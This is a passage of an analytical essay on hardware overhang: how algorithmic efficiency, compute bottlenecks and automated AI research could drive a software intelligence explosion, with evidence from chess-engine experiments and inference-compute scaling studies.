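Hardware can get far ahead of software only if the two advance separately. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that they do, with chips improving steadily while researchers wait for rare insights. But researchers may need bigger machines to find better software, or the software may work well only on bigger machines. In either case, software improves roughly when hardware does, and no large gap opens. If researchers can instead improve software a great deal on the machines they already have, today's data centres could support much more capable AI than they run now, and a series of discoveries could produce it without new chips.

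### Improvements that pay off only at scale

By one widely used estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given ability by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this reduction came from. They trained small transformers, removed the period's improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss.

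Most of the improvements each cut compute by less than half. Together, and including the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. The group then added estimates from other studies for three things it had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs (twofold), better training text (threefold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold). This brought the total to about 76-fold, while the gain the group was trying to explain was roughly 22,000-fold.

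They found most of the missing factor by changing the size of the networks. They trained series of transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the recurrent design widely used before transformers), each ranging from 1.6 million to about 20 or 30 million parameters. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

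The scaling law explains why the gap widens. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is *A*₁/*C*^*b*₁ for the old design and *A*₂/*C*^*b*₂ for the new one. If a developer trains the new design with compute *C*, then

compute the old design would need / *C* = constant × *C*^(*b*₂/*b*₁ − 1).

When the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If *b*₂ is a quarter larger than *b*₁, the saving grows tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute. Researchers call an improvement whose saving grows with compute a scale-dependent innovation.

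Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A second scale-dependent change, DeepMind's Chinchilla rule for balancing network size against training text, cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together cut it by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade's algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law would give in ten years.

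These totals extrapolate about five orders of magnitude past the data, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, as Anson Ho points out in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that gives his own views. Researchers also know much less about how to tune large LSTMs than large transformers, and better settings could narrow the gap between them. The two changes still account for most of the explained progress if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured. But a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and the group ran no experiments on training data, which Ho thinks may have contributed more than algorithms.

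If the result holds, part of what people have counted as software progress was really hardware growth. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The series gets 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so it shows no progress by that second comparison. The gain over LSTMs can keep growing without any new invention, as long as developers keep buying more chips.

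Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case. The usual formula multiplies software quality by training compute. Suppose instead that

ability = the lesser of (software quality, training compute) × training compute.

If software quality and compute are both 10, ability is 100. Raising software quality to 1,000 while compute stays at 10 changes nothing, although the usual formula would give 10,000. If compute then also rises to 1,000, ability reaches a million. Under these assumptions, much better software would not increase ability until there were machines large enough to use it.

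The same paper offers a different reading of the evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept making those runs larger. They had little reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of a fixed amount of hardware. Researchers facing a lasting limit on compute might look for such algorithms and find them, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

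Scale-dependence weakens the overhang argument in one way and strengthens it in another. It slows software progress whenever hardware stops growing, so today's machines are less likely to hold a large reserve of untapped software gains. But it also makes an idea more valuable if it is found late. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer had about a 77-fold advantage over LSTMs at the scale of 2017, the year it appeared. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, developers would have gained a factor of several hundred at once, because the larger machines it benefits from would already have been running.

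### How much compute an experiment needs

Developers also use a lot of computing power to look for improvements. Experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Small experiments can mislead. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Small experiments can also miss ideas that help larger models. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, or training it to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but both became very important for the much larger GPT-4 and GPT-5.

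Some past innovations did not need large machines. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 improvements used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computation went into developing each one. Among those that took substantial resources, the amount doubled every year. But about half of the 36 could still have been developed under a cap of either eight H100s or the total computation used to train GPT-2.

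A count of this kind weights all improvements equally, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a very few matter far more than the rest. The most valuable one on their list was the transformer, which its inventors trained on only eight GPUs. Its full value became clear only on machines thousands of times as large. So a small group can find an important design with little hardware, even if it cannot tell how important the design is.

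### What the record shows

Shulman and Sandberg inferred that software doesn't simply follow hardware, because hardware grew far faster than machine intelligence in the decades after 1970. But AI programs got almost none of the extra computing power before 1990, a period Moravec called the "big freeze", which weakens the first twenty years of that evidence. Since then, hardware, data and algorithms have improved together, so the overall record can't be used to separate their effects.

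A better test is to hold the task fixed and measure how much less computation it takes each year. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such results in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). OpenAI found that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training compute needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Someone who had kept the machines of 2012 or 2019 could have used these improvements without buying new hardware.

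Gains like these do not occur in every field. Eth and Davidson also cite a study of how fast algorithms in general improved on very large problems over several decades. Close to half of the families of algorithms hardly improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. Software can therefore advance a long way without more hardware, but this depends on the problem, and nobody knows which group a future AI design would belong to.

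Researchers made all of these discoveries while their access to computing power was growing. The fixed-task figures show that old machines can run the new software, but not that researchers limited to old machines would have found it.

### Why the yearly estimates differ

Estimates vary widely of how fast the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls. Ho's essay compares studies that he and his colleagues published in 2024 and 2025 with others by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill and colleagues. It also gives his best guess, in which he tries to include every stage of training.

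| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher's median result, 2025 | 16-fold | – |
| Scher's overall guess, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Over ten years, a 16-fold yearly fall reduces the requirement about 19 million times as much as a threefold one.

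The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, while the later ones also include some of the gains from post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant or teach it to reason. Developers publish very little about how much compute post-training takes.

The methods differ as well. Scher mostly used a simple method: choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how quickly that amount fell. Only a handful of models reach any given level, so the results vary widely. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall 244 million-fold in a year. The 2024 study instead fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems,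 on the assumption that all developers have equally good software at any moment. That assumption is false, and Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as little as a ninth of the study's estimate.

Training a small model on a larger one's output, as with DistilBERT, inflates some estimates of software efficiency, because developers usually report only the small model's compute. This part of the progress depends on hardware, since somebody has to build the large model first. Developers also tune their models to well-known tests, which exaggerates progress on anything the tests don't cover.

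Ho guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year, but he finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone could explain this. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks do not look very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent innovations both played a large part. As evidence for the role of data, he notes that models improved in the year before his essay even though training compute grew little. Of all software improvements, carefully chosen text and better practice problems for reinforcement learning may need new hardware least.

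### AI systems that improve AI software

So far, people have found nearly all of these improvements. If AI systems could do the research instead, each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, which could find the next gain sooner. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating while hardware stays fixed. Within months or years, it would produce the more capable AI that existing machines could already run with better software.

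The first automated researchers could be numerous from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in doing what would occupy a person for a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

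10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 20 million researchers.

The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. The leading developers employ thousands of researchers.

More researchers speed up progress, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Eth and Davidson's condition compares these two effects. A supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper derives it from a standard model of innovation. Let *S* be the quality of the software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

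rate of improvement = *S*^(1−*β*) × *L*^*λ*,

where *λ* measures how much extra labour helps and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, labour grows in proportion to software quality, so *L* = *kS*. Substituting this and dividing by *S* gives

yearly growth rate = *k*^*λ* × *S*^(*λ*−*β*).

If *λ* is larger than *β*, growth gets faster as the software gets better. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β*. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If efficiency doubles more than once, the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

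Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. Later estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues used the averages from that work, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, to calculate the effect of full automation. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half software improves ten times as fast as today. The formula can only describe the early part of this process, because continuing the series would fit infinitely many doublings into 19 months, which is impossible.

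Uncertainty about yearly progress makes *r* uncertain too. If efficiency and research effort both triple each year, *r* is 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold, *r* is log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1. But the historical data come from years when training compute was growing quickly. If that growth produced much of the measured progress, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, research effort contributed less and *r* would be lower on fixed hardware. After making both corrections, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had before.

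### The compute bottleneck

The model above leaves out experiments. A million AI researchers with no spare chips to test their ideas might achieve little more than a thousand. Economists have a formula for this sort of problem, and Davidson applies it to AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* the research labour and *Y* the pace of software progress, then

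*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

The weight *α* measures how much compute matters compared with labour, and *ρ* measures how well one can replace the other. If *ρ* is negative, neither is enough without the other. The formula has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that *ρ* stays the same however much the mix of inputs changes.

Set *K* and *L* to 1 for today's amounts, so that *Y* is also 1, and give the two equal weights. Now hold *K* fixed and let *L* grow without limit. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero and leaves

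*Y* = (½)^(1/*ρ*) = 2^(−1/*ρ*).

With *ρ* = −0.2, software could improve at most 2⁵, or 32, times as fast as today, even with an unlimited number of researchers. The table shows how the pace depends on *ρ* and the number of researchers.

| *ρ* | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
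| −0.1 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI had raised this objection before Davidson's note. It cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a *ρ* of about −0.4, and concluded that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Published estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. The ceiling limits only the speed of research, and research that has reached it slows down again as ideas get harder to find.

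The ceiling is very sensitive to the weights, although Davidson treats them as less important than *ρ*. The ceiling equals *α*^(1/*ρ*). If developers spend their money efficiently, *α* is roughly the share of research spending that goes on compute. By one 2024 estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Taking *α* as two thirds lowers the ceiling at *ρ* = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. With *α* at one third, the ceiling would be 243.

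### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks *ρ* for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He points out that existing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. An automated research effort could change that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have in abundance. A factory may need years to do that, but fast-thinking AI systems might need only weeks.

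The economic studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one. Researchers with better judgement could need less computing power, for instance by choosing more informative experiments and stopping bad ones early.

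Davidson's most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiments researchers rely on. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability, so the supposedly fixed supply of experiments grows. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and their number does not grow. Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

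That evidence is weaker than it looks. If much of the measured progress came from larger training runs revealing the value of a few old ideas, progress could have continued even while the discovery of new ideas slowed. Chan and colleagues also report an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. In that case greater efficiency doesn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and for the largest models by the same factor. Nobody knows yet whether experiments must grow that way. Scaling laws give some reason to think they don't, since developers already predict some results of large runs from very small ones.

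Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He doubts that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of ten, given how much they could optimise, and he somewhat doubts any ceiling below 30. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He adds that a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked every route to better AI, including small experiments, better data and better tools around an existing model.

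AI researchers, unlike human ones, run on chips, which counts against his argument. On fixed hardware, every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments, so *K* falls as *L* rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

If *ρ* is −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 10, and a millionfold increase by a factor of 24. If *ρ* is 0, the factors are 32 and 1,000. Davidson concludes that limited compute would probably do little to stop an explosion early on but could well stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho leans towards thinking that compute will be a strong bottleneck, but his estimate for a gain of that size once AI has automated the research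 is about 15%, which is within Davidson's range.

### Is the loop closing?

By September 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research work done by AI under only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. The systems still fail at some tasks that experienced people can do, such as certain debugging problems from OpenAI's research.

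Heavy use of AI does not by itself make progress self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to raise research productivity for that to happen. They multiplied three numbers, and progress sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they took as 1 because efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The second is the gain in ability from greater training efficiency. They measured ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests, and estimated that a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The third is the increase in research productivity from each extra point, which must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

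Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. If the whole effect built up over those 16 points, then each point was worth

4^(1/16) − 1 = 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably lower still. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But 9% is an average, and the latest points may be worth more than the early ones.

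The result also depends on how fast software improves. Replacing threefold a year with Ho's figure of tenfold doubles the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to roughly 7%, which the survey figure would already exceed. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold since developers began running so many AI coding systems, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold developers are on.

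A more direct test was less favourable to automated research. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of speed. Agents may find the easy improvements quickly but be poor at finding the rest. The test covered only one task, the agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and newer models may do better.

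Acceleration could also stop because AI improves only some parts of the software. If training has two steps that each take half the compute, and AI systems make one of them need almost no compute, the total falls only by about half. Amdahl's law describes the same limit on the gain from adding processors. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the steps that AI cannot improve take nearly all the compute. They also think AI may become very good at optimising code and proving theorems, where a program can check the answer at once, without becoming much better at work that takes months to judge.

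Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how fast AI progress can amplify itself when an improvement helps research only after developers have built it into the next model. If each improvement leads to twice as much further improvement in the next generation, and a generation takes six months, the effect at most doubles every six months, however many researchers are at work. Progress can also be fast without this amplification because developers are spending more, so a steep rise in test scores does not show that progress is amplifying itself.

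Large training runs currently take three months or more. If a developer completed four in a year, achieving the 100,000-fold gain that Davidson and Ho consider in that time would require each new model to be about 18 times as efficient as the last. Developers might shorten the cycle by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by using efficiency gains to finish each run sooner. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method could be taken.

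## How much ability extra hardware adds at once

Shulman and Sandberg's fifth premise is that more hardware makes an AI more capable. Suppose the owners of a new AI have a thousand times the hardware that one copy needs. A twenty-year delay produces about that surplus if hardware doubles every two years. The owners can run a thousand copies, run one copy faster, or build a single system that is larger or thinks for longer.

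### Copies, speed and size

Running more copies takes the least preparation, because each copy can work on its own chips and needs little contact with the others. It helps most when a job splits into separate parts, such as reading a thousand documents. The copies can also all attempt the same problem. If each attempt has a chance *q* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, then

chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

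With *q* = 1%, at least one of a hundred copies succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of a thousand almost always does. But somebody still has to recognise the correct answer among a thousand attempts, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake. If the problem needs an idea that the model can't produce, *q* is zero and extra copies don't help.

A faster copy of an AI can speed up work that can't be divided among many copies, because it finishes each step sooner. But adding GPUs does little to speed up a single copy, and a faster chip hard-wired for one model, like Taalas's, can't run a new design. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten the wait for physical events. If an AI chemist takes one day to plan an experiment and then waits nine days for the result, thinking a thousand times as fast cuts the ten days to slightly more than nine. The chemist could run many experiments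 at once, but would need laboratories as well as computers.

A developer who enlarges a network has to train it again. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network *k* times as large needs *k* times as much text, so training it takes about *k*² times as much compute. With a thousand times the hardware and the same number of months, the developer can therefore train a network only about 32 times as large, and has to find 32 times as much text to do it.

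The larger network also needs more chips, which must exchange partial results at every step over links much slower than their memory. Hardware spread across distant data centres can run a million separate copies of a network far more easily than one network a million times as large.

A model can think for longer without retraining, but this takes time. At 100 tokens a second, it needs about 28 hours to write ten million tokens and eleven and a half days to write a hundred million, even if other chips are idle. To use surplus chips immediately, their owners would have to divide the thinking among parallel copies of the model, which works only if the problem can be divided.

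### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a test of what hardware adds, because an experimenter can change the computer and keep the program, or the reverse. Players also have Elo ratings, which predict results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, then the stronger player's odds of winning are

odds = 10^(*d*/400),

counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

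In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong user hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still match Kasparov at chess with modern software. The tests used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs without a neural network, and imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions it could examine. The program played about 10,000 matches against slowed versions of itself and against older programs. Using published benchmarks, hippke then converted each limit into a speed in MIPS.

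At about 100,000 MIPS, the speed of a 2019 desktop computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At 68 MIPS it reached 2,850, Kasparov's level. Intel's 100-megahertz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. With the right software, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. Deep Blue had about 44,000 times as much computing power, by Moravec's estimate. Hippke also compared Stockfish with the leading desktop programs of the past, and by that measure put the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

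The same figures show how much surplus hardware adds to a program that has just reached the level of the best human. Going from 68 to 100,000 MIPS is a 1,500-fold increase, slightly larger than Shulman and Sandberg's thousandfold surplus. It raised Stockfish's rating by 550 points, or about 174 for each tenfold increase. At 550 points above Kasparov, Stockfish's odds against him would be about 24 to 1.

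Readers discussing *Measuring hardware overhang* found several weaknesses in it. Hippke had given the imaginary 486 one gigabyte of memory, which almost no such machine had, but thought correcting this would shorten the overhang by less than a year. MIPS was also an imperfect measure. In the benchmarks hippke cited, a 150-megahertz Pentium examined about 20 positions per million instructions and a much newer AMD processor about 47, so converting by MIPS made old computers look about twice as fast as they were. Both corrections are small compared with a factor of a hundred or more.

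One reader made a more basic objection, that the experiment shows an overhang only in hindsight. It proves that the computers of 1994 could have played far better, but not that today's could, since chess programs may now be close to the best possible. The reader gave adding whole numbers as an example of a task that never had an overhang, because the first method any sensible person would try is nearly optimal. Hippke also guessed that further improvements on very slow machines would soon run out.

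Neural networks were less suited to old machines. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around one, reached about 3,000 points on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 did so with half the compute. Some networks would not have run for lack of memory, and training them on such a computer would have been infeasible.

### Old chess programs on modern computers

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano divided progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing way to separate them. He proposed measuring how many times less compute a new program needs to match an old program running at the old computer's speed, and how many times more an old program needs to match a new program running at the new computer's speed. If the second ratio is much larger than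 the first, part of the progress came from adapting programs to bigger computers.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested how much a faster processor improved Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the 1990s. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium. On a modern rented processor, which let it examine about 200 times as many positions per move, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drawing 18 and losing the rest. These results gave Rebel a rating of 2,689, which was 941 points below Stockfish but 274 points higher than on the Pentium.

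| Programs compared | Increase in hardware speed | Rating gap | Part that hardware closed | Part left to software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 200-fold | 1,215 | 274 (23%) | 77% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, ratings from games with many programs | 8-fold | 379 | 189 (50%) | 50% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, ratings from games with each other | 8-fold | 631 | 189 (30%) | 70% |

The last two rows differ because games between versions of the same program exaggerate the rating gap. Rebel's result is also uncertain by 63 points either way, so the share due to hardware is between 17% and 28%. Its two starting ratings came from different lists, and hippke played only fast games.

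Hippke explains Rebel's small gain by diminishing returns. Doubling the speed of a very slow program adds about 300 points, but after ten more doublings, the next one adds only about 30. Hardware therefore explains a smaller share of the improvement over longer periods. Another possible reason is that Rebel's programmers designed it for slow computers, which is the adaptation Christiano wanted to measure. Nobody ran both halves of the test on Rebel, but the two Stockfish versions provide a rough check. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, and the newer version could match the older one with about a thirtieth of the compute. These ratios are nearly equal, so adaptation seems to have mattered little between 2013 and 2021, although the second ratio comes from only ten games.

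What counts as software is also debatable. Since version 12, Stockfish has included a small neural network trained on modern computers. Christiano had asked experimenters to exclude knowledge gained this way if they could, because it would make human programming look more productive than it was.

Some of Christiano's readers doubted that progress in chess was a good guide to progress in AI. One argued that chess programs had improved unusually slowly and steadily, through many small tricks, and that Christiano had picked chess because it is easy to measure. On other problems, this reader said, a single paper had cut the compute needed by twenty orders of magnitude. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances through many small tricks, and that he knew of very few such breakthroughs on problems people already cared about.

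*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reaches a very different split between hardware and software, using ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computing power explained 88% of the differences in rating. But hardware and software improved in the same years, so some of the gains associated with computing power may have come from software. Hippke's experiments are smaller and rougher, but they change one factor while holding the other fixed, which makes them better evidence about what extra hardware does on its own.

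### Training longer or thinking longer

Older-style chess programs have no training phase, so they can't show whether extra hardware helps more in training a system or in running it. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the effects of both in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game by self-play.

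In Hex, ten times the training compute raised a program's rating by about 500 points, and a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of their games. Jones notes that a player with twice the compute would also win two thirds of the time if each player drew as many random numbers as they had compute and the highest number won. Perhaps extra compute in Hex simply gives a program more strategies to choose from, though he says the similarity may be a coincidence.

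Performance rose smoothly with compute on every board until it reached perfect play, without the sudden jump Jones had wondered about. On the 9 × 9 board, one gaming GPU could train a program almost to perfect play in less than three hours, and extra hardware could not have taken it past that limit. The minimum compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each step up in board size.

To measure the effect of running compute, Jones varied how many positions a finished program examined before each move, from 1 to 512. Ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the running compute. A developer with idle chips and no time to retrain could therefore get the benefit of a tenfold training run by giving the existing model about 15 times the running compute, but would need the extra compute at every move. That may be a small amount for one difficult question, but for a model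 that millions of people use all day, it soon exceeds the compute needed to retrain.

Search can also substitute for training compute only over a limited range. Jones's standard program examined 64 positions per move, and his largest search examined eight times as many, which by his rule is equivalent to about a sixfold increase in training compute. For any one network, the benefit of searching further eventually levelled off.

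### Exponential hardware and linear gains

Each tenfold increase in compute raises all these ratings by a roughly fixed amount, or less. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses this pattern to argue against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He writes that exponential growth in computing capacity has brought linear gains at best across almost any measure of performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of 33 million, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent.

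His main evidence is the study by Thompson and colleagues, which covers five fields. Ten times the computing power was associated with gains of 246 Elo points in Go and about the same in chess, a third of a degree in the accuracy of three-day weather forecasts, and 6.7 points on a 100-point score for predicting protein shapes. It was also associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the drilling success rate at the oil company BP. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, had earlier drawn a similar lesson from chess and found it very plausible that designing better machines has the same diminishing returns.

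If Thorstad is right, a 1,000-fold hardware overhang is worth only three equal steps on whatever scale measures ability. But his argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. Elo is by definition a logarithmic measure of playing strength, a number proportional to a player's odds of winning. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), which covers several board games, uses playing strength itself, which grows as a power of training compute. The 242-point gain in the historical chess record multiplies the odds by 4, which is less than proportional to the extra compute. Jones's 500-point gain in Hex multiplies them by about 18, which is more than proportional.

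The other three fields use ordinary scales, so this reply doesn't apply to them. But forecast error can't fall below zero, a protein score can't exceed 100, and the share of a company's wells that succeed can't exceed 100%. None of these measures could have grown exponentially for long, however good the computers became. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that does show exponential gains.

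One possible measure of ability is the length of the tasks a model can do. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the limits of what leading models can solve without writing out their reasoning, both in the time people need and in the number of tokens a reasoning model needs. A tenfold increase in tokens corresponded to about a sevenfold increase in human time. If the relation also holds when models write out their reasoning, a model that can make good use of ten times as many tokens could do tasks about seven times as long. The news site The Decoder reports a similar relation, a power law between human time and an agent's token use, across 289 programming and cybersecurity tasks (*UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*).

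Even a small gain can have a large effect. AI Impacts imagines that each doubling of hardware adds 20 points to an AI's IQ, a logarithmic return like those Thorstad describes. If 20 points above the cleverest person were enough to solve scientific problems that thousands of researchers had failed to solve, one doubling would produce a huge increase in discoveries. The numbers are invented and don't show that intelligence works this way, but the example does show that we can't tell from a logarithmic curve alone how much harm or benefit a hardware surplus could cause. Weather forecasting is a real example. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, so improving them by a third of a degree may justify a great deal of computing.

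Thorstad's objection is strongest against the idea that a thousand times the hardware makes an AI a thousand times as intelligent. It is weaker against the overhang argument, which only requires the extra hardware to raise an AI's ability past an important threshold, such as being able to do a researcher's job.

### What more thinking bought in 2025 and 2026

Language models now provide more direct evidence, because developers can give a finished model more tokens for each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of doing so. The researchers, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and its earlier work was summarized when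 it became too long. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct.

AISI has run similar tests on cyber-attacks, including a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. Two smaller studies examined models that anyone can download. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested a version of DeepSeek's R1 on competition mathematics, allowing it between 500 and 16,000 tokens, and *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared accuracy with the number of operations per question.

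| Task | Increase in running compute | Gain | Where it levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (AISI) | 1 to 10 million tokens | About 25% | Some tests still rising well past the usual allowance |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | 10 to 100 million tokens | Up to 59% | No levelling off seen |
| Competition mathematics (*When More Thinking Hurts*) | 500 to 6,000 tokens | From 28% to 50% correct | Each extra 500 tokens added less |
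| Easier mathematics (*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers*) | Not a fixed multiple | Rapid at first | Below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question |
| Medical conversations (The Decoder) | Beyond the usual allowance | Little | Within the usual allowance |

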